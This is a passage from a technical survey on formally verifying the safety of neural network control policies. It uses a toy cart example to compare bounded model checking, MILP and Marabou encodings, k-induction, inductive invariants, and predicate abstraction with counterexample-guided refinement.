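Solvers built for networks treat the ReLU as a constraint of its own. Marabou, the successor to the Reluplex solver described earlier, first computes the range of values each neuron can take and splits a ReLU only if both cases remain possible. But it works with real numbers, so its solution may give fractional values to integer variables such as the cart's position. If no real values satisfy the constraints, no integers do either. If the solution happens to be all integers, it is valid. Otherwise, Vinzent and colleagues choose a variable with a fractional value and split its range. Suppose we ask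 whether the cart can move from a position of at most 6 to one above 6. Marabou could return x = 5.3, where the policy still chooses right and the cart moves to 6.3. The search then tries x ≤ 5, from which the cart reaches 6 at most, and x ≥ 6, where the policy chooses left. Neither branch has a solution, so the cart cannot make this move.

In the bounded check, this result limits the cart to 6 or below in every state of the path, so the second neuron is inactive in all 103 copies. Of the 206 ReLUs, 100 remain to be split. Vinzent and colleagues also use Marabou's bounds to fix ReLUs before calling Z3, but in the single-step queries of their abstraction method. They found that solving larger problems with that method depended on not using Z3 for queries that contain the network. Their bounded-length baseline still used Z3, which may partly explain why it never got past 12 steps.

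Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), the third option, is a standard technique in logistics and scheduling, with highly developed commercial solvers. A MILP consists of linear constraints in which some variables must be integers. A ReLU becomes four inequalities with one extra variable d that is 0 or 1. For the cart's first neuron, whose sum z = x − 4 lies between −4 and 6, they are

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
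- h ≤ 6·d
- h ≤ z + 4·(1 − d)

The inequalities force h = z when d = 1 and h = 0 when d = 0. The constants 6 and 4 come from the range of z. Larger constants would also be correct, but they would slow the solver down, because it starts by letting d take fractional values and checking what the inequalities allow. At x = 4, where the true value of h is 0, the relaxed inequalities allow h to be as high as 2.4. Replacing both constants with 1,000 would raise that limit to 500, which gives the solver almost no useful information before it starts splitting.

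Akintunde and colleagues used a single large constant in their 2018 encoding. By 2022 they were computing a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. They also describe the indicator constraint, an alternative without such constants that switches an equation such as h = z on or off depending on d.

MILP has two drawbacks for proofs. It cannot express strict inequalities, so ties need ≥ or a small safety margin. Its solvers also use rounded arithmetic. The 2018 paper acknowledges that this could in theory produce a wrong verdict, though none occurred in the experiments.

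#### One query or many

A solver can receive the whole formula at once or a separate query for each sequence of operators. Fixing the sequence removes every "or" from the step parts, leaving only the ReLUs to split. The number of sequences grows as 4^L for the cart, but most can be ruled out without considering the network. At L = 8, only one of the 65,536 sequences, eight successful moves to the right, covers the distance from x = 2 to x = 10. The solver then needs to check only that sequence against the network, and the sequence fails because the network does not select right at x = 6. At L = 9, 18 of 262,144 sequences cover the distance.

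Separate queries can also run in parallel. In 2022, Akintunde and colleagues introduced a parallel algorithm for environments where an action can have several outcomes. It follows the branches independently and stops as soon as one reaches a violation. This suits what they call shallow bugs, which occur within a few steps of the start. Parallelism speeds up proofs of safety less, because the algorithm still has to finish every branch.

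#### Reusing work

The formula for L + 1 contains nearly all of the formula for L. Many solvers can keep the shared part in memory, along with whatever they have derived from it, and replace only the unsafety condition. The loop above also reuses the result of the previous round through the constraint "state L is safe". For the cart, this constraint lowers the upper bound on the position from 10 to 9.

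A general solver also does not exploit the repetition that comes from all copies of the network being identical. In every copy, the second neuron is active only if the first one is, but the solver may have to derive this fact 103 times unless someone adds it to each copy.

### Horizons in practice

The formula grows quickly with the number of steps. In the 2018 experiments of Akintunde and colleagues, each step added about 1,214 constraints and 246 variables that must be 0 or 1. Their policy balances a pendulum by applying a force to it. The pendulum's motion involves sines, so they trained small networks to approximate these and included the networks in the formula. The verdict therefore applies to the approximated motion, and the approximation errors can add up over the steps. The pendulum could start anywhere in a continuous range of angles and speeds, which would rule out enumeration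 because the range contains infinitely many states.

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, did the same with a recurrent network, whose choice at step t depends on all t observations so far. Their tool therefore writes out a longer network for each step. They compared two ways of doing this, one that multiplies all observations by the input weights at the start and carries the results along until they are used, and one that carries the raw observations. Here a raw observation is two numbers and a weighted one is 16, so at eight steps the formula has 4,970 variables with raw observations and 11,130 with weighted ones.

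The table gives the slowest of four queries at each horizon. The 2019 experiments ran on a weaker computer.

| Steps | Network without memory (2018) | Recurrent, weighted observations (2019) | Recurrent, raw observations (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 s | 0.20 s | 0.25 s |
| 4 | 2.2 s | 7.2 s | 5.4 s |
| 6 | 20 s | 74 s | 14 s |
| 8 | 150 s | 693 s | 0.7 s |

In the 2018 column, the solver's running time nearly triples with each added step, far below the worst case, in which each step would multiply it by 2^246. Each step is a twentieth of a second, so the eight steps cover 0.4 seconds of the pendulum's motion. At the same rate of growth, checking a full second of motion would take about a year and a half.

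The eight-step queries in the last entry of the table finished surprisingly quickly. This may be because the solver can stop as soon as it finds a solution, whereas it must rule out every case to return UNSAT.

The number of ReLUs alone does not explain how many steps a solver can check. Chang and colleagues unrolled a policy for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and checked whether it always reaches the top within T steps. The network had a single hidden neuron, so 38 steps contained only 38 ReLUs, but beyond 38 steps the solver needed more than 60,000 seconds, or almost 17 hours. Each step also involves a choice among three actions and a curved hillside, which multiply the cases to check in the same way as ReLUs. In Cart Pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the solver could not check any of their networks beyond ten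 steps within the same time.

They then converted each network into a decision tree that makes exactly the same choices. The tree for the one-neuron network has three leaves and needs no variables for internal values, and using it raised the limit for Mountain Car from 38 steps to 64. Trees do not make reachability decidable in general, though. According to *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024), systems controlled by trees with conditions as simple as x ≤ c can imitate two-counter machines, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine ever stops. For longer horizons, Chang and colleagues switched to an inexact method, using chains of one-step or two-step queries in which each query passes a box around the reachable states to the next.

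Eliyahu and colleagues applied bounded checks to networks that other researchers had proposed for real computer systems. They chose these systems because the networks are small and their inputs have a clear meaning. Their tool, whiRL, joins k copies of the policy into one larger network and passes it to Marabou. In several of the systems, the input is a record of recent measurements that shifts by one place at every step. Aurora, a policy that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, reads the last ten values of each of three measurements. Eight consecutive inputs contain 240 numbers, but because the inputs overlap, at most 51 are independent.

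Eliyahu and colleagues had to alter the policies somewhat before checking them. Aurora used a smooth activation function, so they replaced it with ReLUs and retrained the network. The policies for video streaming and job scheduling originally sampled actions from a learned distribution, but the versions they checked always take the top-ranked action.

Some requirements were of the form "the policy must eventually do the right thing". A single bad state cannot violate such a requirement, so whiRL searched for a loop of states in which the right thing never happens. For Aurora, it found one in seconds with k = 2. Even on a perfect connection, the policy can lower its sending rate to the minimum and stay there. Another requirement was that Aurora must eventually slow down if it keeps losing data. whiRL found no violation of it for k up to 8, but the search took seconds for k up to 3, minutes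 for k from 4 to 6, and hours for k = 7 and 8. From k = 9 on, it did not finish within 24 hours.

Pensieve, the video-streaming policy, has 384 neurons to Aurora's 48, yet its queries for k = 8 took only about an hour. Part of the difference is probably due to the start conditions. Pensieve starts with an almost empty record, which fixes most of its inputs, while Aurora may start from any record. Pensieve's input also includes the number of video segments left, which falls at every step, so no state can recur and there are no loops to find. Eliyahu and colleagues instead looked for k steps in a row without the right choice. They found that in a short video (36 seconds for k = 8), the policy can choose the lowest quality for every segment after the first, even though the connection could support higher quality.

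These results fit what Biere and colleagues designed the method to do. It finds short violations quickly, even from huge or infinite sets of start states, but has trouble showing that no violations exist. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) name the lack of proofs for long runs as whiRL's main limitation, and they add k-induction in whiRL's second version to overcome it.

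Later software has made bounded checks easier to set up. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, present a tool called Reinfier. The user describes the bounds, the steps and the requirement for any k in a script of about a dozen lines, and the tool translates it for one of several existing solvers, such as Marabou. Reinfier can also vary a number in the requirement and search for the point where the verdict changes. For the cart, it could search for the largest start position from which the policy is still safe, which is 7, since the policy turns back at 7 but drives on from 8. Every trial value needs its own solver call, so the search is practical only at horizons where a single call is fast.

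Faster solvers and computers extend the horizon only slowly. If the time triples with every step, as it nearly did for the pendulum, a tenfold speed-up adds two steps and a thousandfold speed-up adds six.

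## Turning a bounded check into a proof for all time

A bounded check that finds no violation within L steps does not rule out one at step L + 1. One way to extend the result to all time is to show that every state the policy can ever reach is reachable within L steps. The other is induction, which shows that the policy cannot move from safe states to an unsafe one, however long it has been running.

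### How many steps are enough

The distance to a state is the length of the shortest path to it from the start set. The reachability radius is the greatest such distance over all reachable states. If L is at least the radius, a check of all paths of up to L steps covers every reachable state, and finding no violation proves safety for all time. If L is smaller, the check misses at least one reachable state, which may be unsafe.

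The cart's radius is the 103 steps found earlier, but it rises to 400 with four counters. Adding three harmless variables therefore nearly quadruples the number of network copies that a complete bounded check needs.

In *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005) call any horizon long enough to settle a question a completeness threshold. They point out that the smallest threshold is useless in practice. It is 0 if the system is safe, because there is no violation to find, and otherwise it is the length of the shortest counterexample, so finding it is at least as hard as answering the original question. Practical thresholds, such as the radius, therefore depend only on how the states connect and not on which states are unsafe.

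Hardly anyone knows the radius in advance. Breadth-first enumeration yields it as a by-product, but by then it has already answered the safety question. According to *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024), the existing ways to find the radius essentially compute the whole set of reachable states. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues call it the reachability diameter in *Bounded Model Checking* (2003) and write it as a formula instead. The radius is the smallest i such that every state reachable in i + 1 steps is also reachable in i steps or fewer. This has the form "for every path there is a shorter one", whereas an ordinary solver query checks only whether some path exists. They consider such formulas hard to solve for realistic models, even without a neural network in every step.

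Some tasks have a built-in horizon. A video with a known number of segments ends after that many decisions, so a bounded check of that length is a full proof.

#### The longest path without a repeated state

A shortest path never visits a state twice, so the longest loop-free path from the start set is at least as long as the radius. Its length can therefore safely replace the radius, and an ordinary solver can search for it by checking whether there is a path of i steps on which all states differ.

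For the cart, the longest such path has 204 steps. It goes from x = 0 to x = 6 in six steps without a failure, then alternates between failed and successful moves, switching between positions 5 and 6 until the counter is full. To confirm that no longer path exists, the solver has to refute a formula with 205 copies of the network and 21,115 pairs of states that must differ. Clarke and colleagues found an encoding in which the formula grows only slightly faster than the path, but the formula still contains all the network copies.

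Here the substitute is only twice the radius, but the gap can be far wider. Suppose moves could fail at any counter value, and a failed move could set the counter to any value. Every reachable state would then lie within five steps of the start, but a loop-free path could visit all 700 in 699 steps. *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (2020) cites a theorem that for infinitely many systems the longest loop-free path is exponentially longer, in the number of state variables, than the corresponding shortest-path bound. Finding the length of the longest loop-free path is NP-hard even when all the states are written out, and harder still for systems described by variables and operators. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) concludes that this length is not a practical threshold.

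The crudest bound is the total number of states minus one, which is 1,099 for the cart and about 1.1 billion with four counters.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, carrying a bounded check through to a full proof takes doubly exponential time, while visiting the states one by one takes only singly exponential time. This is because the threshold can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and the solver's time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

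### Induction over k steps

Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck introduced a way to stop earlier, now known as k-induction, in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (2000). It requires the solver to return UNSAT on two queries. Step(s, t) stands for one move under the policy, including the network copy and the bounds on the variables.

```
base(k):  for each L from 0 to k−1, there is no solution to
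              Start(s0)
              Step(s0,s1), ..., Step(s(L−1),sL)
              Unsafe(sL)

step(k):  there is no solution to
              Safe(s0), Safe(s1), ..., Safe(s(k−1))
              Step(s0,s1), ..., Step(s(k−1),sk)
              Unsafe(sk)
```

The base case is the bounded check from the previous section. The step formula has no start condition, so its path may begin in any state, reachable or not.

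Together, the base and the step formula prove safety for all time. Suppose some run reached an unsafe state, and take the first one on that run. By the base, it comes after at least k moves, so the k states just before it are all safe. But by the step formula, k consecutive safe states are never followed by an unsafe one.

If the base formula has a solution, the policy is unsafe. If only the step formula has one, the check is inconclusive, because the path may start in a state that the policy never reaches. The usual response is to raise k and try again.

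On the cart, the step formula has solutions for every k up to 101 and none at k = 102. With k = 1 the solver returns x = 9 followed by x = 10, since the network chooses right at 9. With k = 2 it returns 8, 9, 10. No other position leads to 8, because the policy turns left at 7, but a cart at x = 8 with an empty counter can fail 99 times before it moves on. That gives a path of 101 safe states that ends in a crash. With k = 102, the base must cover 101 steps, two fewer than checking up to the radius.

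K-induction can also be worse than the plain check. If the cart always started with a full counter, no move could fail and the radius would be 4, but k would still be 102 because the step formula does not include the start condition. Clarke and colleagues observe that in the worst case k can be as large as the completeness threshold, and that running the bounded check up to the threshold is then easier.

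Biere and colleagues describe a refinement, due to Sheeran and colleagues, that requires all states on the path in the step formula to differ. This misses no real violations, since any reachable unsafe state is also reachable without repeating a state. In a finite system, the refinement guarantees that for any safe policy, induction succeeds at some k. It doesn't help with the cart, because each failed move raises the counter and so produces a new state. If we drop the counter from the model, as suggested in the section on enumeration, a failed move leaves the state unchanged. Induction then never succeeds without the refinement, because the cart can stay at x = 8 forever, but k = 3 is enough with the refinement.

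### What an invariant adds

The paths that spoil the cart's proof all begin at x = 8 or x = 9, where the cart never goes. The remedy is to tell the solver so. An inductive invariant is a condition that every start state satisfies and that no move under the policy can break. It therefore holds in every reachable state. For the cart, x ≤ 7 is one:

- Every start state has x ≤ 2.
- From x ≤ 6, one move leads to 7 at most. From x = 7 the cart could reach 8 only by going right, but the policy goes left there.

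With x ≤ 7 added to the step formula, k = 1 is enough, because one move from a state with x ≤ 7 cannot reach 10. The invariant alone proves safety, since no state with x ≤ 7 is unsafe. The only query that involves the network has one copy of it and two ReLUs, and it stays the same however many counters the cart has.

| Argument | Network copies in the largest formula, one counter | Four counters |
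|---|---|---|
| Bounded check up to the radius, if known | 103 | 400 |
| Finding the longest loop-free path | 205 | 799 |
| k-induction alone | 102 | 399 |
| Invariant x ≤ 7 | 1 | 1 |

The same applies to any policy. At best, a network behaves sensibly in the states it encountered in training, but the step formula covers all other states too. The step can therefore fail for a property that holds in every reachable state, since "not all true properties are inductive" (TU Graz lecture slides, 2026). Raising k removes only those unreachable states from which the system cannot stay safe for k steps before failing, whereas an invariant can remove unreachable states all at once.

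Every safe system has a suitable invariant, because the set of its reachable states is one, but finding one that fits in a short formula is hard. For the cart, we could guess the form x ≤ b and check, for each b from 2 to 9, whether the policy can cross from x ≤ b to x > b. Only 6 and 7 pass. A bound of 5 fails because the cart moves on to 6, and 8 fails because the network moves the cart further from there. A binary search that tried 5 and then 8 could therefore fail to find an invariant. With dozens of variables, it is unclear even what form to guess. General model checkers such as nuXmv automate the search with methods such as IC3, which builds an invariant from many one-step queries. We discuss their results on planning benchmarks later.

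### Induction on real policies: whiRL 2.0

For each k, the second version of whiRL, by Amir and colleagues, first runs a bounded query to look for a violation from the start states and then tries an inductive proof. If neither gives an answer, it raises k. To keep the queries manageable, the tool tightens the bounds on the neurons and requires consecutive inputs to have the same values for the measurements they share.

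Their main test case was again Aurora, the data-sending policy with 30 inputs and 48 hidden neurons. Its single output is positive to speed up sending and negative to slow it down. The requirements were liveness properties, which say that something good must eventually happen. The inductive query is satisfiable if there can be k consecutive states, starting anywhere, in which the good thing never happens. An UNSAT result therefore means that the good thing happens at least once in every k decisions.

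Aurora is a favourable case for this, because Amir and colleagues allowed every state as a start state. With no unreachable states, the inductive query cannot raise the kind of false alarm that the cart suffers from. They reported two proofs:

- On an excellent connection, Aurora eventually speeds up. This took a few seconds with k = 2.
- On a poor connection, it eventually slows down. This took about 4.5 hours with k = 5, where the formula contains 240 ReLUs.

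Neither can be accepted as stated today. Yang and colleagues checked the same requirements with Reinfier, which also offers k-induction, and found that the second is false. They traced the discrepancy to a wrongly encoded property, and report that whiRL's authors confirmed the mistake. The same mistake may well explain why the first version of whiRL found no violation of this requirement for k up to 8.

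The first proof is hard to reconcile with the loop the original whiRL found, in which Aurora stays at its minimum rate on a perfect connection. Yang and colleagues list "must eventually speed up" as false according to both tools. Both tools do prove a weaker requirement, that Aurora does not keep its rate unchanged forever. The k = 2 result probably concerns that weaker requirement, which would mean the 2021 paper describes the result too strongly.

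#### Searching for bounds

whiRL 2.0 also has a semi-automatic search for invariants. Like Reinfier, it looks for the value of a chosen quantity at which the solver's answer changes. In this way it found, within seconds, a limit on how sharply Aurora can cut its rate in one decision on an excellent connection. It also searched for the conditions under which Aurora is sure to slow down.

These facts about the network are useful, but each describes a single decision. To use such a bound as an invariant like x ≤ 7, we would also have to show that the next input stays within the range where the bound holds. The search also assumes a single tipping point, which the cart's bounds do not have.

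Aurora reads a history of sending ratios, the rate at which data leaves the computer divided by the rate at which it arrives. Amir and colleagues retrained the network several times to a similar reward. In some copies, every failure to slow down involved a history whose highest ratio was at least twice its lowest. In others, the absolute size of the ratios mattered. Yang and colleagues later searched for the lowest ratio from which Aurora provably slows down, with ratios capped at 100, and got 50.11, almost exactly half the cap. This fits the first pattern and suggests that the original requirement fails because it allows any ratios between 2 and 100 in the same history.

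#### Pensieve and DeepRM

For Pensieve, the video-streaming policy, the first version of whiRL had neither proved nor refuted that the policy lowers the video quality in time on a poor connection. The second version proved it with k = 1 in about 20 minutes. The proof assumes four-second segments that take between 4 and 15 seconds to download, so that every segment takes at least as long to fetch as to watch. It covers only download times in steps of 0.1 seconds, not the values in between.

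For DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs to a cluster, Amir and colleagues let the inputs for processor and memory use take any value between 0 and 1 instead of using induction. This merges all levels of use into one case. The solver then proved within seconds that, with five identical jobs in the queue, the policy always prefers starting job 2 to waiting, even when the cluster is completely full. The earlier version had found only individual examples of this mistake.

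### Learning the invariant

For systems with real-valued states, control engineers often express an invariant as a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state. The number is low for start states and high for unsafe ones, and no run can cross a dividing value in between. For the cart, the position x works, with 7 as the dividing value. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) defines a version based on k-induction and states that a system is robustly safe exactly when such a function exists. As with invariants, the hard part is finding one.

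One approach is to train a second neural network as the certificate. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that learned certificates generally do not formally guarantee safety. Its method treats the learned function as a candidate and uses network verification tools to look for a set of states that no run can leave. Any set it returns is invariant, but it may not find one.

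Combining this idea with k-induction makes more certificates acceptable, because the function may briefly violate the usual one-step condition as long as it recovers within k steps. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) learns a model of the system from a single recorded run, and also learns a neural certificate, which an SMT solver then checks. In experiments, it found certificates where the ordinary one-step kind failed, but the solver still limits the size of the systems the method can handle. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) instead relaxes the conditions by spreading the proof over several functions, so that each can be simpler.

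Marzari and colleagues judge that certificate methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", since someone must also verify the learned certificate. That seems right, though the shift can help a lot. The cart's invariant reduced the number of copies of the network in the formula from 103 to one.

An invariant can also come from outside the network. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns a simple program that imitates the policy, along with an inductive invariant for that program. At runtime, the program overrides the network whenever the network's action could break the invariant. The guarantee covers the network and the program together, but the network alone may still be unsafe.

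*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug dosing, describes a related method, VerSAILLE, that needs no override. Engineers specify which actions are acceptable in each state and use a theorem prover to prove that any controller that follows these rules is safe forever. A network verifier then checks that each of the policy's decisions follows the rules. Any network that passes therefore has the same guarantee. The method has worked on benchmarks for aircraft collision avoidance.

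## Grouping states by predicates

The invariant x ≤ 7 proves the cart safe with a single copy of the network, but someone has to find it first. Policy predicate abstraction (PPA) can find such conditions automatically. It groups the states, works out which groups the policy can reach, and splits the groups further if the result is too coarse. Vinzent and colleagues introduced PPA in 2022, extending the predicate abstraction that Graf and Saïdi devised in 1997 for systems without a learned policy.

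### Groups and the moves between them

A predicate is a true-or-false constraint on the state variables, such as x ≥ 8. Two states belong to the same group, or abstract state, if each predicate in a given list has the same truth value in both. The predicates x ≥ 8, x ≥ 9 and x ≥ 10 have eight combinations of truth values, but only four are possible, which gives the groups x ≤ 7, x = 8, x = 9 and x = 10. None of the predicates involves the cart's counter, so the group x ≤ 7 contains 8 × 100 = 800 states.

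The abstraction has a transition from group A to group B under a label if the policy chooses that label in some state in A and the label can lead from that state to a state in B. One such state, called a witness, is enough, even if the policy chooses other labels in every other state of A.

```
for each group A that contains a start state:
    add A to seen and to the queue

while the queue is not empty:
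    A = the oldest group in the queue (remove it)
    for each operator o and each group B:
        ask the solver for a state s in A such that
            o's guard holds in s,
            o's update takes s into B, and
            the policy chooses o's label in s
        if there is one and B is not in seen:
            add B to seen and to the queue

if no group in seen contains an unsafe state: return SAFE
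otherwise: return "unsafe path in the abstraction"
```

The search works like the enumeration search but explores groups instead of individual states. A program can compute the successor of a concrete state directly, but any group might be a successor of a group A. The tool therefore builds each candidate successor B one predicate at a time and drops combinations that cannot occur, such as x ≥ 9 true and x ≥ 8 false.

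If the abstraction is found safe, the policy is safe too. Replacing each state in a real run of the policy with its group gives a path through the abstraction. If the run begins in a start state, the path begins in a group containing a start state, and each step of the run gives an abstract transition between the corresponding groups. If the run reached an unsafe state, the search would therefore have found a group containing one.

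The reverse does not hold, because each abstract transition can have a different witness. Spurious paths arise when one step enters a group at one state and the next leaves it from another state that the policy cannot reach.

### Making each test affordable

With the three predicates above, the cart's safety depends on whether the policy can move from x ≤ 7 to x = 8. The query for a successful move to the right is

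```
bounds    0 ≤ x ≤ 10,  0 ≤ c ≤ 99
group A   x ≤ 7
guard     x ≤ 9
update    x' = x + 1,  c' = c
group B   x' = 8
network   left and right, computed from x as before
policy    right > left
```

Only x = 7 satisfies every line before the last. At x = 7, the output for left is 3 and the output for right is 1.5, so the last line fails and the query has no solution.

The formula contains one copy of the network, however long the paths are. It adds the system's own move to a step-wise check, and Marzari and colleagues note that most scalable approaches rely on step-wise verification. But a search may need to check thousands of these formulas. When Vinzent and colleagues gave each one directly to the general-purpose solver Z3, the search finished in only a few of their test cases.

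Several techniques reduce the computation needed. The first checks, without the network, whether the operator can lead from A to B at all. Starting from x ≤ 7, the cart's four operators and four groups give 16 combinations, and this check eliminates 11 of them. With four counters, it eliminates 29 of 40.

For the rest, the tool uses Marabou, which treats the integer variables as real numbers. If Marabou finds no solution, the transition does not exist. If it finds a fractional solution, accepting it could add a transition that the policy can never make.

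The branch-and-bound search described earlier makes the check exact again, or the tool can pass the query back to Z3, using Marabou's bounds to fix some of the ReLUs in advance.

Vinzent and colleagues compared these options. Adding a preliminary Marabou check before Z3 helped but was still quite ineffective, and fixing ReLUs brought substantial further gains on some tasks. Branch and bound, which used Marabou for every query containing the network, performed best among the exact versions. It was only slightly slower than accepting the real-valued answers without an exact check.

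One variant first checks whether the policy chooses a given label anywhere in the group. If it does not, the tool can skip all operators with that label. This sometimes saved time when there were many small groups, but usually lost time when there were a few large ones, where the extra query itself takes a long time.

### Choosing the predicates automatically

In 2022, people still had to supply the predicates, which Mazouni and colleagues saw as an important limitation of the method, along with its need for full access to the network and a formal model of the task. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) removed the need to supply predicates by using counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). The tool starts with no predicates, looks for an unsafe path in the abstraction, and checks whether the path is real. If it isn't,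 the tool uses the reason to add predicates.

For the cart, this takes four rounds.

| Round | Predicates | Groups reached | Unsafe path in the abstraction | Why it is spurious | New predicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | all states together | no move needed | no start state has x = 10 | x ≥ 10 |
| 2 | x ≥ 10 | x ≤ 9, x = 10 | one move right | one move reaches 3 at most | x ≥ 9 |
| 3 | x ≥ 9, x ≥ 10 | x ≤ 8, x = 9, x = 10 | two moves right | two moves reach 4 at most | x ≥ 8 |
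| 4 | x ≥ 8, x ≥ 9, x ≥ 10 | x ≤ 7 | none | | |

Each new predicate is the weakest precondition of a constraint, which is the least demanding condition before a move that guarantees the constraint after it. The tool computes it by substituting the update into the constraint. For the update x := x + 1, the constraint x ≥ 10 becomes x + 1 ≥ 10, or x ≥ 9. Going back another move with the same update gives x ≥ 8. These predicates let the abstraction track at every point on the path whether the constraint will hold at the end.

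In round 4, the policy is safe because it cannot leave the group x ≤ 7. This group is the invariant from the previous section, and the tool finds it without being given its form. Adding counters does not change the predicates or groups. With four counters, enumeration has to visit 700 million states, while the abstraction still has four groups and reaches one of them.

Ordinary predicate abstraction ignores the policy, so it would continue past round 4, because the cart can move from 7 to 8 when no policy restricts it. It would add the predicates x ≥ 7, x ≥ 6 and so on down to x ≥ 3, and then find the path of eight successful moves to x = 10, which is real without the policy.

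#### When the policy is the reason

All the spurious paths in the table fail because the system cannot follow them. With a policy, a path can also be spurious because the policy would not choose it, even though the system could take it.

For example, suppose that the cart's moves never fail and that it starts at any x from 0 to 7 with c = 0. A different network also reads c and chooses right at x = 7 if c ≥ 50, but otherwise behaves as before. This policy is safe because c stays at 0. But with the three predicates from the table, the group x ≤ 7 includes states with every counter value. A state such as x = 7, c = 60 is a witness for moving to x = 8, and the abstraction has an unsafe path of three moves right.

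The tool first checks the path without the network and finds that the system allows it from the state x = 7, c = 0. It then evaluates the policy on each state of this run. At the first state, the policy chooses left, so the run is not a real counterexample.

The ideal new predicate would describe the boundary between the states where the network chooses right and those where it chooses left. Finding an exact description is still an open problem, so Vinzent and colleagues approximate it in one of two ways:

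- Witness splitting separates the state on the run from the witness, using the variables in which they differ. Here they differ only in c, and the new predicate is c < 60.
- Concretization exclusion separates the state on the run from all other states, with up to two new predicates per variable. Here the useful ones are x ≤ 6, x ≥ 8 and c ≥ 1.

With witness splitting, the solver may next return a witness with c = 55, then one with c = 52. After at most ten more rounds, the split reaches the boundary at 50 and no witness remains. Exclusion succeeds immediately here because every start state has c = 0. In the experiments, exclusion was faster on 11 of the easier tasks, but witness splitting solved three more tasks overall.

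In both cases, the tool traces the new constraint back along the path with weakest preconditions, as in the table. (The example needs no tracing because the policy deviates at the first state.)

The tool checks only one run for each unsafe path in the abstraction. Another run with the same sequence of moves might be a real counterexample, but searching all of them at once would require a formula with one copy of the network per step, which PPA is meant to avoid. Checking one run at a time may take many rounds to find the right start state. For one of the transport policies, the real unsafe path has a single step, yet the tool needed 22 rounds to confirm it, 20 of them because of the policy's choices. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that it was repeatedly trying the wrong start states. In the block-stacking tasks, by contrast, most rounds dealt with paths that the system itself could not follow.

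#### Why refinement ends

Every round of refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group, so the process must stop if the system has finitely many states. In the worst case, each state ends up in its own group. The abstraction is then identical to the policy-restricted state space, and any unsafe path in it is real. The method is therefore complete for bounded integers, but the argument fails for real-valued variables because the tool could keep splitting a group forever.

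#### Making the rounds faster

The 2022 version always built the whole reachable abstraction so that, after finding an unsafe path from one start group, it could still prove others safe. CEGAR can stop each round at the first unsafe path. To find that path sooner, the tool estimates how far each group is from an unsafe state by counting the predicates whose values differ, and expands the closest groups first. For the cart in round 4, this count is 3 for x ≤ 7 and 1 for x = 9. The estimate often made the tool faster by orders of magnitude, and without it witness splitting solved seven fewer tasks.

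The tool also reuses answers from earlier rounds. If no transition leads from group A to group B, none leads from a part of A to a part of B. If there is a transition, its old witness still proves one between the smaller groups that contain the witness and its successor. Reusing answers saves less time than the guided search.

In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to make witness splitting more selective. The original method splits on every variable in which the two states differ, even if the network's decision does not depend on it. Their version moves variables from their witness values towards the values on the spurious run and uses Marabou to check whether the decision can change. It then splits only on the variables that affect the decision.

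On one six-block task, this reduced the average number of predicates added because of the policy from 18 to 10. But the average number of rounds rose from 21 to 30, and the total number of predicates stayed at 38. No version was clearly best across all tasks. On nine of the 16 tasks that at least one version solved, even choosing variables and split points at random gave a running time of the same order of magnitude as the best version's.

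They also tested where to split. In the counter example, splitting halfway between c = 0 and c = 60 would have finished in one round, but on the benchmarks, splitting at the witness worked better overall. Running times varied a lot with the random seed, probably because refinement depends on which witness the solver returns. The benchmarks may be too small to show whether choosing the split point more carefully is worth the effort.

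### How many predicates to use

n predicates can produce up to 2^n groups. There are often fewer, as with the cart's nested thresholds, but the number multiplies with each variable the predicates cover. A full set of thresholds for the cart has ten for x and 99 for c, and it distinguishes all 1,100 states. With four counters, the full set has 406 predicates and distinguishes 1.1 billion states. When the predicates distinguish every state, PPA does all the work of enumeration and also makes a solver query for each transition.

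Using too few predicates can also increase computation. The network's inputs vary more within a large group, so more ReLUs can be either active or inactive and the solver has more cases to check. When all the cart's states are in one group, both neurons can be either active or inactive. In the group x ≤ 7, only the first neuron can be either, and in a group with a single position, both are fixed. Small groups also rule out more spurious paths, so the search may reach fewer groups.

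An abstraction of intermediate size therefore usually takes the least computation. In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues measured this by adding thresholds gradually, up to the full set. In two block-stacking tasks, the best sizes were 40% and 56% of the full set. At these sizes, the predicates described the blocks exactly but ignored the cost variables, which are irrelevant to safety, and verification proved the policies safe from every start group. For the cart, the corresponding set would be the ten thresholds for x, or 9% of the full set, though CEGAR needs only three of them.

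CEGAR starts with one group that contains every state, so it has to approach the best size from the side that requires more computation. Vinzent and colleagues found that it often reaches that size, with a practical limit of around 80 predicates. Exceptions included two proofs for the sliding-tile puzzle that used 123 and 128 predicates.

Verification can take less computation when it accounts for the policy than when it ignores it. Each query is harder because it contains the network, but the policy rules out most transitions, so the search reaches fewer groups. In the 2022 experiments, this saving outweighed the extra computation for the network queries in several tasks when the predicate sets were large, though the networks were small.

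Grouping did not help in Racetrack, the driving game. No start state was proved safe until the predicates put each state in its own group. This is probably because hitting a wall depends on the car's exact position and speed, so any group of neighbouring states contains one that crashes. Enumeration is better for such a task if the state space is small enough, as it is here. Abstraction works best when a system has many details that are irrelevant to safety, such as the cart's counters.

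### Policies made of decision trees

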